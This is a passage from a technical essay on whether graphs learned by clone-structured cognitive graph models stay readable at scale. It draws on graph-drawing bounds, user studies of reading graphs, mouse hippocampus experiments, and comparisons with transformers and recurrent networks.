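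The text models of Dedieu and colleagues exceed the bound by much more. With 30,000 states, 89,994 edges are the most that a drawing without crossings could have. About nine million transitions remain after the removal of the negligible ones. Even if every pair of connected states has a transition in each direction, that leaves about 4.5 million pairs, 50 times the limit. The crossing lemma, a standard result in graph theory, puts the number of crossings at no less than

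$$\frac{m^3}{64n^2}=\frac{(4.5\times10^6)^3}{64\times(3\times10^4)^2}\approx1.6\times10^9.$$

On a screen with two million pixels, that would be about 760 crossings per pixel. No layout algorithm can avoid this.

The calculation applies to the graph that Dedieu and colleagues trained, and other models of *Paradise Lost* could be sparser. Viterbi training, for example, would leave at most 383,000 transitions, and if many of them connected the same pairs of states, the number of connected pairs could fall below 89,994. The bound would then no longer rule out a flat drawing, though it wouldn't guarantee one either.

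### How large a graph people can read

A person can still read a drawing with some crossings. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly this ability declines. The 22 participants, who had a background in computer science, saw 42 graphs with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. In each graph, they had to find the shortest path between two orange nodes and count the nodes on the way. They could answer "unsure" but could not interact with the drawing.

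| Edges per node | Nodes at which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure" | Edges at that size | Most edges possible without crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 294 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 219 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 144 |

With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, participants answered correctly about 17 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Pupil size and most of the brain measurements indicated that effort rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because participants gave up.

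These thresholds don't carry over directly to floor plans. Yoghourdjian and colleagues generated only one type of graph, modelled on networks such as those in cell biology and the internet. A square grid of 100 cells has fewer than two edges per node and no crossings, and a reader can find a shortest path by counting rows and columns. The text models have about 150 connected pairs per state, so the results probably understate how hard a text model's full graph would be to read.

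Other evidence on size is mixed. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018) surveys empirical studies of such drawings and finds that few address the limits directly. *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (2025) compares four experiments on finding paths. In three, people did worse as the number of nodes grew, but in the paper's own experiment they did better as it grew. The results of all four favoured drawings with nodes and edges over matrices for this task. Showing the transition matrix as a table of shaded squares would therefore remove the crossings but make routes harder to follow.

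People may judge the overall quality of a layout more easily than they follow a path. In *The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings* (2024), participants compared drawings by their stress, a measure of how far distances on the page depart from distances in the graph. After an explanation and some practice, novices were right 75.2 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Graphs of 50 nodes were no harder to judge than graphs of 10. A reader might notice that a map is badly distorted but still be unable to find a route on it.

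### Lipton's argument about size

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) made a similar point before CSCGs existed, arguing that no type of model is interpretable in itself. In the strictest sense, which he calls simulatability, a model is transparent if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Because human cognition is limited, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

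Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have a huge number of nodes while each decision follows a single short path. Similarly, in a CSCG of the deterministic room with two objects, an agent that knows its state can find the next one with a single lookup, although nobody could take in all 884,736 states. A person could check a proposed plan in the same way, one row at a time.

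The text models fail both tests. They have an average of 1,100 clones per symbol, so updating the belief after one character takes about 1.2 million multiplications, or about 12,000 if the reader skips the zeros. At one multiplication per second, even the 12,000 would take more than three hours.

Experiments on how quickly transparency declines with size have covered only small explanations. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules about the preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens. Their six experiments had 367 participants, not counting those who failed the practice questions. Each additional rule added about a second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. The researchers found no clear effect on accuracy, possibly because they had told participants to put accuracy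 before speed.

In the experiments on the number of rules, questions about a change to the inputs took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and people got them wrong more often. Asking what an agent would do if an edge were removed is a question of this kind. These results fit Lipton's argument, but sets of ten rules are far smaller than the sizes at which he expects transparency to fail.

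### Reading without the whole picture

A defender of large CSCGs can reply that people use a city map by searching for an address, looking at one neighbourhood or asking for a route, without taking in every street. Yoghourdjian and colleagues mention a few studies of graphs with hundreds or thousands of nodes, all of which used filtering or grouping so that participants saw only a small part of the graph. In their own study, properties of the whole drawing, such as its size and crossings, generally affected difficulty more than properties of the path itself, so hiding irrelevant nodes should help.

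Local views work well for some large graphs. In the deterministic room with two objects, each state has at most three successors, so a view of everything within three moves has at most 40 nodes, regardless of the model's total number of states or its graph's dimension. In the *Paradise Lost* model, a state has about 300 successors, and two steps could reach all 30,000 states. A viewer could show only the most probable successors, but someone would have to choose a cutoff, and the view would omit rare transitions.

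Grouping nodes is less reliable. It worked for the maze of sixteen rooms, where the graph of groups was a small flat map. In the room with two objects, if the agent seldom moved the objects or the door, community detection would ideally find 4,608 groups of 192 nodes each. Each group would be a readable floor plan with headings, but the graph connecting the groups would have four dimensions, two for each object's position. For *Paradise Lost*, the groups that Dedieu and colleagues published spell words, but a reader would still need an overview of how the groups connect, which would have 3,000 nodes if the average group had ten states.

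The groups also need names, which can slow readers down. In the study by Lage and colleagues, people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring condition had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out. Names could still help someone who uses the same map every day, but Lage and colleagues did not test this.

A computer can answer exact queries about a graph that is too large to draw. For example, to find out whether an agent can reach the laboratory without passing a checkpoint, it can ignore the checkpoint states and search the rest of the graph. With 884,736 states and three actions, the search follows at most about 2.7 million transitions, which is easy for a computer. The answer covers every route in the model, including those that a person looking at a drawing would miss. Finding an equally exact answer inside a large neural network would usually be much harder.

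Research on classifiers supports this contrast. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their decisions. Under standard assumptions, these questions are strictly easier to answer for a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees than for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) develops a query language and illustrates it on trees with 500 leaves, which few people could take in at once.

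But some questions about a model are hard to answer even when all of it can be inspected. A minimum sufficient reason is the smallest set of input values that by itself guarantees the model's decision. Finding one is NP-hard for a single decision tree, as *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) notes, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies trees and rule lists because full access to a model doesn't ensure that explanations are feasible to compute.

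The corresponding question for a CSCG is which past observations are enough to establish that the agent is in a particular state. Checking one set takes a single forward pass, but 20 observations have about a million subsets. The results on classifiers don't show how hard this search is for a CSCG.

Queries also depend on someone knowing what to ask. A person looking at a drawn floor plan might notice a tunnel that nobody had suspected, but a search for routes to the laboratory would reveal the tunnel only if it led there. A more general query could partly solve this problem by listing edges that act as shortcuts. The computer would temporarily remove each edge in turn and measure the shortest remaining route between its two ends. In an open grid this detour takes three moves, whereas for a false edge between opposite corners of the six-by-eight room it would take 12. The list would also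 include doors and staircases, so a person would still have to decide which entries were errors.

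## Whether other models trained in the same mazes yield maps

The clearest CSCG drawings come from small, flat worlds, which may partly explain why the drawings are readable. Training other models in the same worlds is one way to test this. If a neural network trained in a small maze also yields a recognisable map, the maze explains some of the readability. If the network predicts as well as a CSCG but yields no clean map, the difference must come from the model or its training.

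Whether other models yield maps depends on what counts as a map. A researcher can train a separate decoder to work out the agent's location from a network's internal activity. If the decoder succeeds, the activity contains the location, but the decoder learned from the true positions and may have done much of the computation needed to extract it. It is harder to show that the activity falls into separate states and that the moves between those states match the floor plan. A CSCG meets a still stricter standard, because it also uses the transitions between its states to make its predictions.

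### Mice on two nearly identical tracks

The most detailed comparison is *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (2025), in which Weinan Sun, Johan Winnubst and colleagues recorded brain activity in mice learning a task, then trained several models on a symbolic version of it.

Eleven mice ran on a treadmill with their heads fixed, facing screens that showed a 230 cm corridor. On each trial, water was available in either a near zone at 130 cm or a far zone at 180 cm, and a pattern on the walls early in the corridor indicated which. The near and far tracks otherwise looked the same, so the mouse had to remember the pattern while it ran past plain grey walls. These walls are aliased in two ways, since the four grey stretches of each track look alike and each also looks like its counterpart on the other track.

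Sun and colleagues imaged about 4,700 neurons per mouse in an average session, in the CA1 region of the hippocampus, and followed nearly 4,000 of them across sessions. For each position, they correlated the activity of all recorded neurons on the near track with their activity on the far track. A high correlation means the same neurons are active in both places, while a correlation near zero means the places have separate patterns, which the researchers call orthogonalized.

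In most mice, activity patterns in the grey stretches were moderately similar at first. By the third session, the patterns for stretches within the same track had become distinct. The pattern just before the far reward zone then began to differ between the two tracks, generally followed by the pattern before the near zone. The patterns at the beginning and end of the corridor stayed similar, as one would expect, because a mouse there doesn't yet know what the next trial will be. In a plot of one representative mouse's activity, the corridor ended up as a ring that splits into two strands and rejoins. Not every mouse followed this sequence, and in some, activity already differed between the tracks when recording began.

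The neurons also behaved more like discrete states than like a measure of distance. When Sun and colleagues lengthened the grey walls for three trained mice, neurons normally active just before the near reward stayed active along the whole added stretch on near trials. On far trials, the activity jumped ahead to the pattern for the stretch before the far reward, then reset when the near reward zone came into view.

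### Which models separated the tracks

The models received one symbol for each 10 cm of corridor. Each trial for the CSCG was a sequence of 26 symbols drawn from a set of eight. The model had 100 clones of each symbol, or 800 states in total. An exact model of the task needs only 40 states, because the two tracks can share six at the start and six at the end, and each needs 14 of its own in between. Sun and colleagues trained the CSCG with EM on batches of 20 random trials, then applied Viterbi training before drawing the graph, which showed two branches joined by a shared section.

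They also trained several neural networks to predict the next symbol. The simplest were recurrent networks with 200 to 5,000 units and different activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. The others included LSTMs and a small four-layer transformer. A network of spiking neurons had no prediction task and learned by a local rule that changes a connection according to the timing of the neurons' activity.

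| Model | Separate patterns for the two tracks after training | Same order of learning as the mice |
|---|---|---|
| CSCG | yes | yes |
| Recurrent network, softmax activation | yes | no |
| Spiking network, local learning rule | yes | no |
| Recurrent network, rectified linear or sigmoid activation | no | – |
| LSTM | only with an added penalty | – |
| Transformer | no | – |

The networks without separate patterns still predicted the next symbol accurately. Suppose, for example, that a network has two units, and its state is (10, 1) on the near track and (10, −1) on the far track. The two states point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. If the output layer ignores the first unit and multiplies the second by 5, a logistic function turns the results, 5 and −5, into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. The prediction is nearly perfect even though the states are nearly identical.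 Sun and colleagues explain more generally that prediction requires the states to differ only in the few directions that the output layer uses, and the rest of the activity can be anything.

A softmax activation changes this by making the units compete. One version raises each unit's input to the eighth power and divides by the total:

$$y_i=\frac{u_i^8}{\sum_j u_j^8}.$$

If two units have inputs of 1 and 2, their outputs have a ratio of 1 to 256. A few units therefore take nearly all the activity, and contexts in which different units are most active have almost no activity in common. The spiking network has similar competition. The recurrent networks had the same kind of task and the same objective, but only those with competition between units developed separate patterns. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the study about what produces separate states.

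The clones in a CSCG compete because the model's activity is a probability distribution over states. When the model is certain of its state, a single clone has all the probability. Two places that need different predictions must use different clones, so their activity patterns don't overlap. Once the CSCG had learned to predict the task, separate patterns were almost guaranteed, so its match with the final state of the mice is not very surprising.

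The LSTM reached the same result only when its training penalised similarity between its activity on near trials and on far trials. This penalty requires each trial to be labelled as near or far, and the CSCG had no such labels.

The transformer result is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues examined the last layer before the output, which is used to predict the next symbol. Two grey positions that are both followed by more grey wall require the same prediction, so similar activity in that layer is expected. A transformer can also look back at earlier symbols instead of carrying a memory forward. A map could be present in another layer, or the model could work without one.

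### The order of learning

Only the CSCG consistently separated the places in the same order as the mice, starting with the grey stretches within a track, then the stretch before the far reward, and finally the stretch before the near reward. In the other models that ended with separate patterns, the stretch before the near reward often separated earlier than, or at the same time as, the one before the far reward.

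This is stronger evidence for the CSCG than its final state, but it depends on how the experimenters coded the reward. The model can take only one symbol at a time, so Sun and colleagues presented the sight of the reward zone before the water, because a mouse sees the zone before reaching it. When they reversed the order, the final graph was the same, but the CSCG often separated the stretch before the near reward first, unlike most mice.

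The lengths of the ambiguous stretches may explain the change. When the sight comes first, four symbols that are identical on both tracks lie between the wall pattern and the first reward symbol that differs, and another four lie between that symbol and the next difference. When the water comes first, the earlier gap shrinks to three symbols and the later one stays at four, so the stretch before the near reward becomes easier to learn.

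The comparison also excludes 2 of the 20 CSCG runs and 27 of the 42 runs of one softmax network, presumably because their correlations never fell below the threshold used to time the separation.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the CSCG may owe its success to EM, to its discrete states, or to the way it separates hidden dynamics from observations. Their experiments can't isolate the cause, because no model had one of these features without the others. Nikzad and colleagues' gradient-trained version has the same kind of states but does not use EM. Training it on the two tracks would show whether the order of learning comes from the algorithm or the model.

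Even if the CSCG is the best model of how mice learn, this is little evidence that large graphs would be readable. The task has 40 states arranged in a split ring, which almost any layout would make readable.

### Maps decoded from predictive networks

Researchers had decoded maps from neural networks before. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in simulated houses. The agents sensed only their own movement and used an LSTM as memory. They succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in houses that were new to them. A separate decoder could use the memory to reconstruct a map of the free space around the agent's route, but the memory tended to lose detours the agent had made while exploring.

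In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2024) trained a network to predict the next image as an agent moved through a virtual landscape. The network received no coordinates, but its internal activity reflected distances in the landscape, and many of its units, like place cells, were active only in particular areas.

These results are evidence that models other than CSCGs can learn maps, and they come from richer environments than grids of coloured cells. But the maps are spread across the activity of many units, and a person can see them only through a decoder or a plot against true positions. The maps don't include a list of states and transitions to look up.

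Units with place fields are also weaker evidence of a map than they seem. The abstract of a recorded talk, World Wide's *Building and Using a Cognitive Map*, describes recurrent networks trained to predict sequences of observations. The networks reliably developed spatially tuned units, but these were not enough to form a map of the environment's geometry, which emerged only when the network's dynamics supported prediction several steps ahead. Raju and colleagues likewise warn that place fields contain no information about connections.

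### A transformer that produces a graph

Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues extracted the graph from a neural network that most closely resembles a CSCG drawing. Its nodes are the codes from a transformer's discrete bottleneck, and its edges are the frequent transitions between them. A small network predicts the next observation from the current code and the next action.

Each four-colour room measured 15 by 20 cells and contained one patch in two places. Training used 2,048 random walks of 400 steps. To test planning, the researchers took a new walk and had the model find a route between the agent's positions at steps 50 and 350. The walk already connects these positions in 300 steps, so the model had to find a shorter route. The shortest routes averaged about 11 steps.

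An ordinary transformer has no map to search, so the researchers sampled 100 random continuations from it and looked for ones that seemed to end at the goal. For the versions with a bottleneck, they ran a standard shortest-path program on the extracted graph. The last column below covers only the problems that a model solved.

| Model | Next observation correct | Found a shorter route | Length compared with the shortest route |
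|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times |
| LSTM | 98.9% | 32.0% | 16.8 times |
| Bottleneck, predicts one observation ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 times |
| Bottleneck, predicts three observations ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 times |
| Bottleneck, predicts the next observation and the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.0 times |

All five models predict about equally well, but their planning success ranges from 7 to nearly 100 per cent. The bottleneck alone was not enough for reliable planning. The planner followed false shortcuts in the one-step model's graph and did worse with that graph than with no map.

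The ordinary transformer's low score shows that random continuations are a poor way to plan, since few of them pass near a given goal and the model can't tell one cell of a given colour from another. The transformer may still have a map, but Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues did not score one from its internal activity, so their comparison concerns maps that a planner can use.

The environment's influence is clearest where the transformer and the CSCG were trained on similar data. In simulated 3D rooms with an agent that turned and stepped forward, the transformer's graph had four nodes for each location, one per heading. Raju and colleagues had found the same structure with a CSCG in a different room. For the synthetic text dataset GINC, both models' graphs formed five clusters, one for each of the dataset's sources. The two models have little in common apart from their discrete states, so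 these shapes come from the data.

The bottleneck becomes less readable in the 3D rooms. With a single bottleneck, training failed to converge, so the researchers used four in parallel. Each node then corresponded to a group of similar combinations of four codes. The four codes were almost copies of one another, and did not each describe a different aspect of the situation, such as the location or the heading. A simple classifier could predict one code from the other three 99 per cent of the time.

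The transformer can also map new rooms without further training. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues trained it on many rooms of six by eight cells. The colours differed between rooms, but the same groups of cells always shared a colour. After training on more than 5,000 rooms, it produced nearly correct maps of new ones from the walk alone. A CSCG can transfer its graph after learning a single room, but it must run EM again to attach the new colours.

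### Whether the transformer uses its map

Nikzad and colleagues object that such a map comes from a post-hoc analysis and that the researchers hand it to an external solver. They write that the network's working representation stays dense and can't be used directly as a map. In their system, the transition matrix is the map, and the model computes with it.

The objection is right about the map's edges but less so about its nodes. Each node is a code, and the transformer's prediction has to pass through the code, so the nodes are part of the computation. The transitions between codes, drawn as edges, aren't part of it, so editing them doesn't change the predictions.

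Training can narrow this gap. The model in the last row of the table was also trained to predict its own next code from the current code and the action, which encouraged consistent transitions. Its graph was the closest to the true room, with a normalised edit distance of 0.118, though its lead over three-step prediction was too small to mean much. Even this model doesn't use the predicted code as its next state.

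The contrast is also less sharp than Nikzad and colleagues suggest. Their cleanest maps show the transitions on a decoded path, counted and thresholded much as the transformer's were, rather than the transition matrix itself. An external solver is not unusual either, since George and colleagues used one for the maze of sixteen rooms. The real advantage of the CSCG is that its matrix determines its predictions, so any edge found in the matrix is one the model uses.

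### Taxi routes and impossible streets

A network can also predict well in a flat environment and still imply a badly wrong map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, with the origin and destination given at the start of each sequence. The next turn the models predicted was almost always legal, and a probe could recover the taxi's location from their activity fairly well.

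The researchers then tested whether the model treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, and whether it distinguished routes that led to different intersections. Models trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. The street map they reconstructed from one model's output included streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over the rest of the city. When they forced the model to take detours, it often failed to reach the destination.

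Even a large city's streets can be drawn as a readable map, but a model that makes accurate predictions about them may not yield one. A transformer trained on random walks through the same streets did much better on the tests than those trained on efficient routes. Most CSCG experiments use random walks, which gives them an advantage unrelated to clones.

A CSCG would not necessarily have recovered the streets, because the next turn in these data depends on the destination as well as the present location. A CSCG trained on them would need a state for each combination of location and destination that affects later turns. For a city with 4,000 intersections, that could be up to 16 million states, and the street map would appear in the graph thousands of times.

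Vafa and colleagues reached a similar result outside navigation in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted them well but did not apply Newton's laws when adapted to related tasks. Accurate prediction again did not show which model of the world, if any, the network had learned.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020), by James Whittington and colleagues, introduced the main rival to the CSCG as a model of the hippocampus. Unlike the CSCG, this model separates the structure of an environment from its contents. One code represents where the agent is in an abstract structure, another represents what the agent senses, and a memory binds the two for the current environment.

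The machine updates its position code with every action, using rules it has learned across many environments, such as that stepping north, east, south and then west leads back to the start. This rule applies everywhere, including in rooms the agent has never visited. A CSCG has no such general rule, so it has to learn each loop from the data, and the 48-cell room has 35 different four-cell squares. The machine's approach also applies to non-spatial structures that follow rules, such as family relationships, where a parent's sibling's niece can be oneself.

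*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) shows that the machine is closely related to a transformer with a modified position code. An ordinary transformer marks positions with sines and cosines, which represent a line. The modified version learns a recurrent position code, which comes to mirror the structure of space in spatial tasks. The failure of ordinary transformers to separate the two mouse tracks therefore doesn't extend to every transformer.

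The researchers behind the CSCG criticize the machine on several grounds. George and colleagues write that it can't plan towards arbitrary goals chosen after training and allows only approximate inference. Raju and colleagues add that it is purely a predictive model, with no graph that someone could modify when a door closes, and that it does not learn hidden graphs from observations as ambiguous as theirs.

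Whittington and McCaffary, with two co-authors, replied indirectly in *How to build a cognitive map* (2022), a review that covers both models. They call the CSCG elegant and credit it with learning rules that are fast, local and biologically plausible. They also say the two models make many of the same predictions about neurons. But they object that a CSCG has to learn each map from scratch and can't benefit from similar maps it has learned before.

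That objection is too strong, because the 2021 paper had already shown a CSCG reusing its transitions in a room with new observations, and later work on graph schemas developed the method. But it is partly right. A schema copies a particular layout, and the agent needed more attempts when the new room had a different size, whereas a rule about steps north and east doesn't depend on the room's size. The reviewers suggest combining the two approaches, with general structure in the cortex and specific maps in the hippocampus.

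The review compares naming each location separately with giving it coordinates. With coordinates, one can calculate the direction to a goal without searching through neighbours, and a new location needs no new label. The position codes of the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine work somewhat like coordinates, and a person may recognise the patterns they form on a floor plan. But no single number represents the door between two rooms, so the CSCG is easier to inspect for a reader who wants to know whether the model represents that door as open.

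### What the comparisons isolate

These studies changed several things at once, but a few of their comparisons are clean enough to separate possible causes.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between units | recurrent network, tracks, prediction task | separate states only with competition |
| Number of observations predicted ahead | transformer, bottleneck, rooms | accurate map with three, false shortcuts with one |
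| CSCG or transformer with bottleneck | GINC text | five clusters with both |
| Efficient routes or random walks | transformer, streets | more consistent map with random walks |

Whether a person can draw a graph seems to depend most on whether the model has discrete or nearly discrete states, because without them there are no obvious nodes. A softmax activation or a bottleneck can produce such states, as a hidden Markov model does. Sparse activity may be enough for separate states, but it doesn't make the connections between them readable. For example, a softmax network may have one active unit per place while its weights remain a dense table of numbers.

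The training objective determines whether the nodes correctly separate the maze's cells. The transformer separated some cells only when it was trained to predict further ahead or to predict its own next code. A CSCG has to separate those cells anyway, because its current state is its only memory.

The environment determines what the correct graph looks like. Every accurate model of a flat room will contain something like a grid, and an accurate model of GINC will have five clusters. Without any clones, the growing map of de Tinguy and colleagues likewise produces a map of connected rooms. Its designers supplied the geometry, though, so it is better evidence about the environment than about what a model can learn.

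The CSCG, the bottleneck transformer and the networks on the mouse tracks all learned worlds whose true graph is small and close to flat. The results show that other models can match the CSCG in such worlds if they have the right constraints. But none of these comparisons varies the environment's dimension while keeping the models the same, so they leave open which models would still have an accurate map of a world too complicated to draw.

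### The missing control

A suitable experiment would give the same high-dimensional task to a CSCG and to neural networks, and score them with the same map test. It would also need a flat world with the same number of states, since otherwise a failure could be due to the task's number of states rather than its dimensionality.

For example, a room of four by four cells with an agent and two distinguishable boxes has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of positions, if they can share cells. Each action moves the agent or one box by one cell, so the graph is a six-dimensional grid with four positions along each axis. A flat room of 64 by 64 cells has the same number of states. In both worlds, the experimenter gives each state a random colour from the same palette, so each colour is about equally ambiguous.

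The flat room has 8,064 connections between neighbouring states, and the six-dimensional world has 18,432. Its walk should therefore be about 2.3 times as long, so that each connection appears in training roughly as often. The CSCG's table would be large but manageable, with about 200 million entries for 12 actions and no surplus clones.

The other models should include the transformer with a bottleneck and two recurrent networks, one with competition between units and one without. The test would use only models that predict equally well on new walks. The experimenter would use each model to decode a new walk into a sequence of states, which are clones in the CSCG, codes in the transformer and clusters of similar activity in the recurrent networks. The map test would compare the transitions between these states with the true graph.

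Nikzad and colleagues present their map test as reusable, and most of it would work here. Their cutoff of 0.2 per cent of the steps would be too high, because an average connection would account for only about 0.01 per cent of the steps in the flat room and about half that in the six-dimensional world. The cutoff would have to be a fraction of the expected number of crossings, and the same for every model.

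If every model recovered the flat room but only the CSCG recovered the six-dimensional one, that would be strong evidence for the model class. If the transformer and the softmax network recovered both rooms, then discrete states and a suitable objective would be enough, and cloning would matter mainly because it makes the transitions explicit. If all of them failed in six dimensions, the small flat rooms would have made all of these models look better than they are. The six-dimensional map would be unreadable as a drawing in every case, because a graph with 4,096 nodes and 18,432 connections can't be laid out on a page without crossings.
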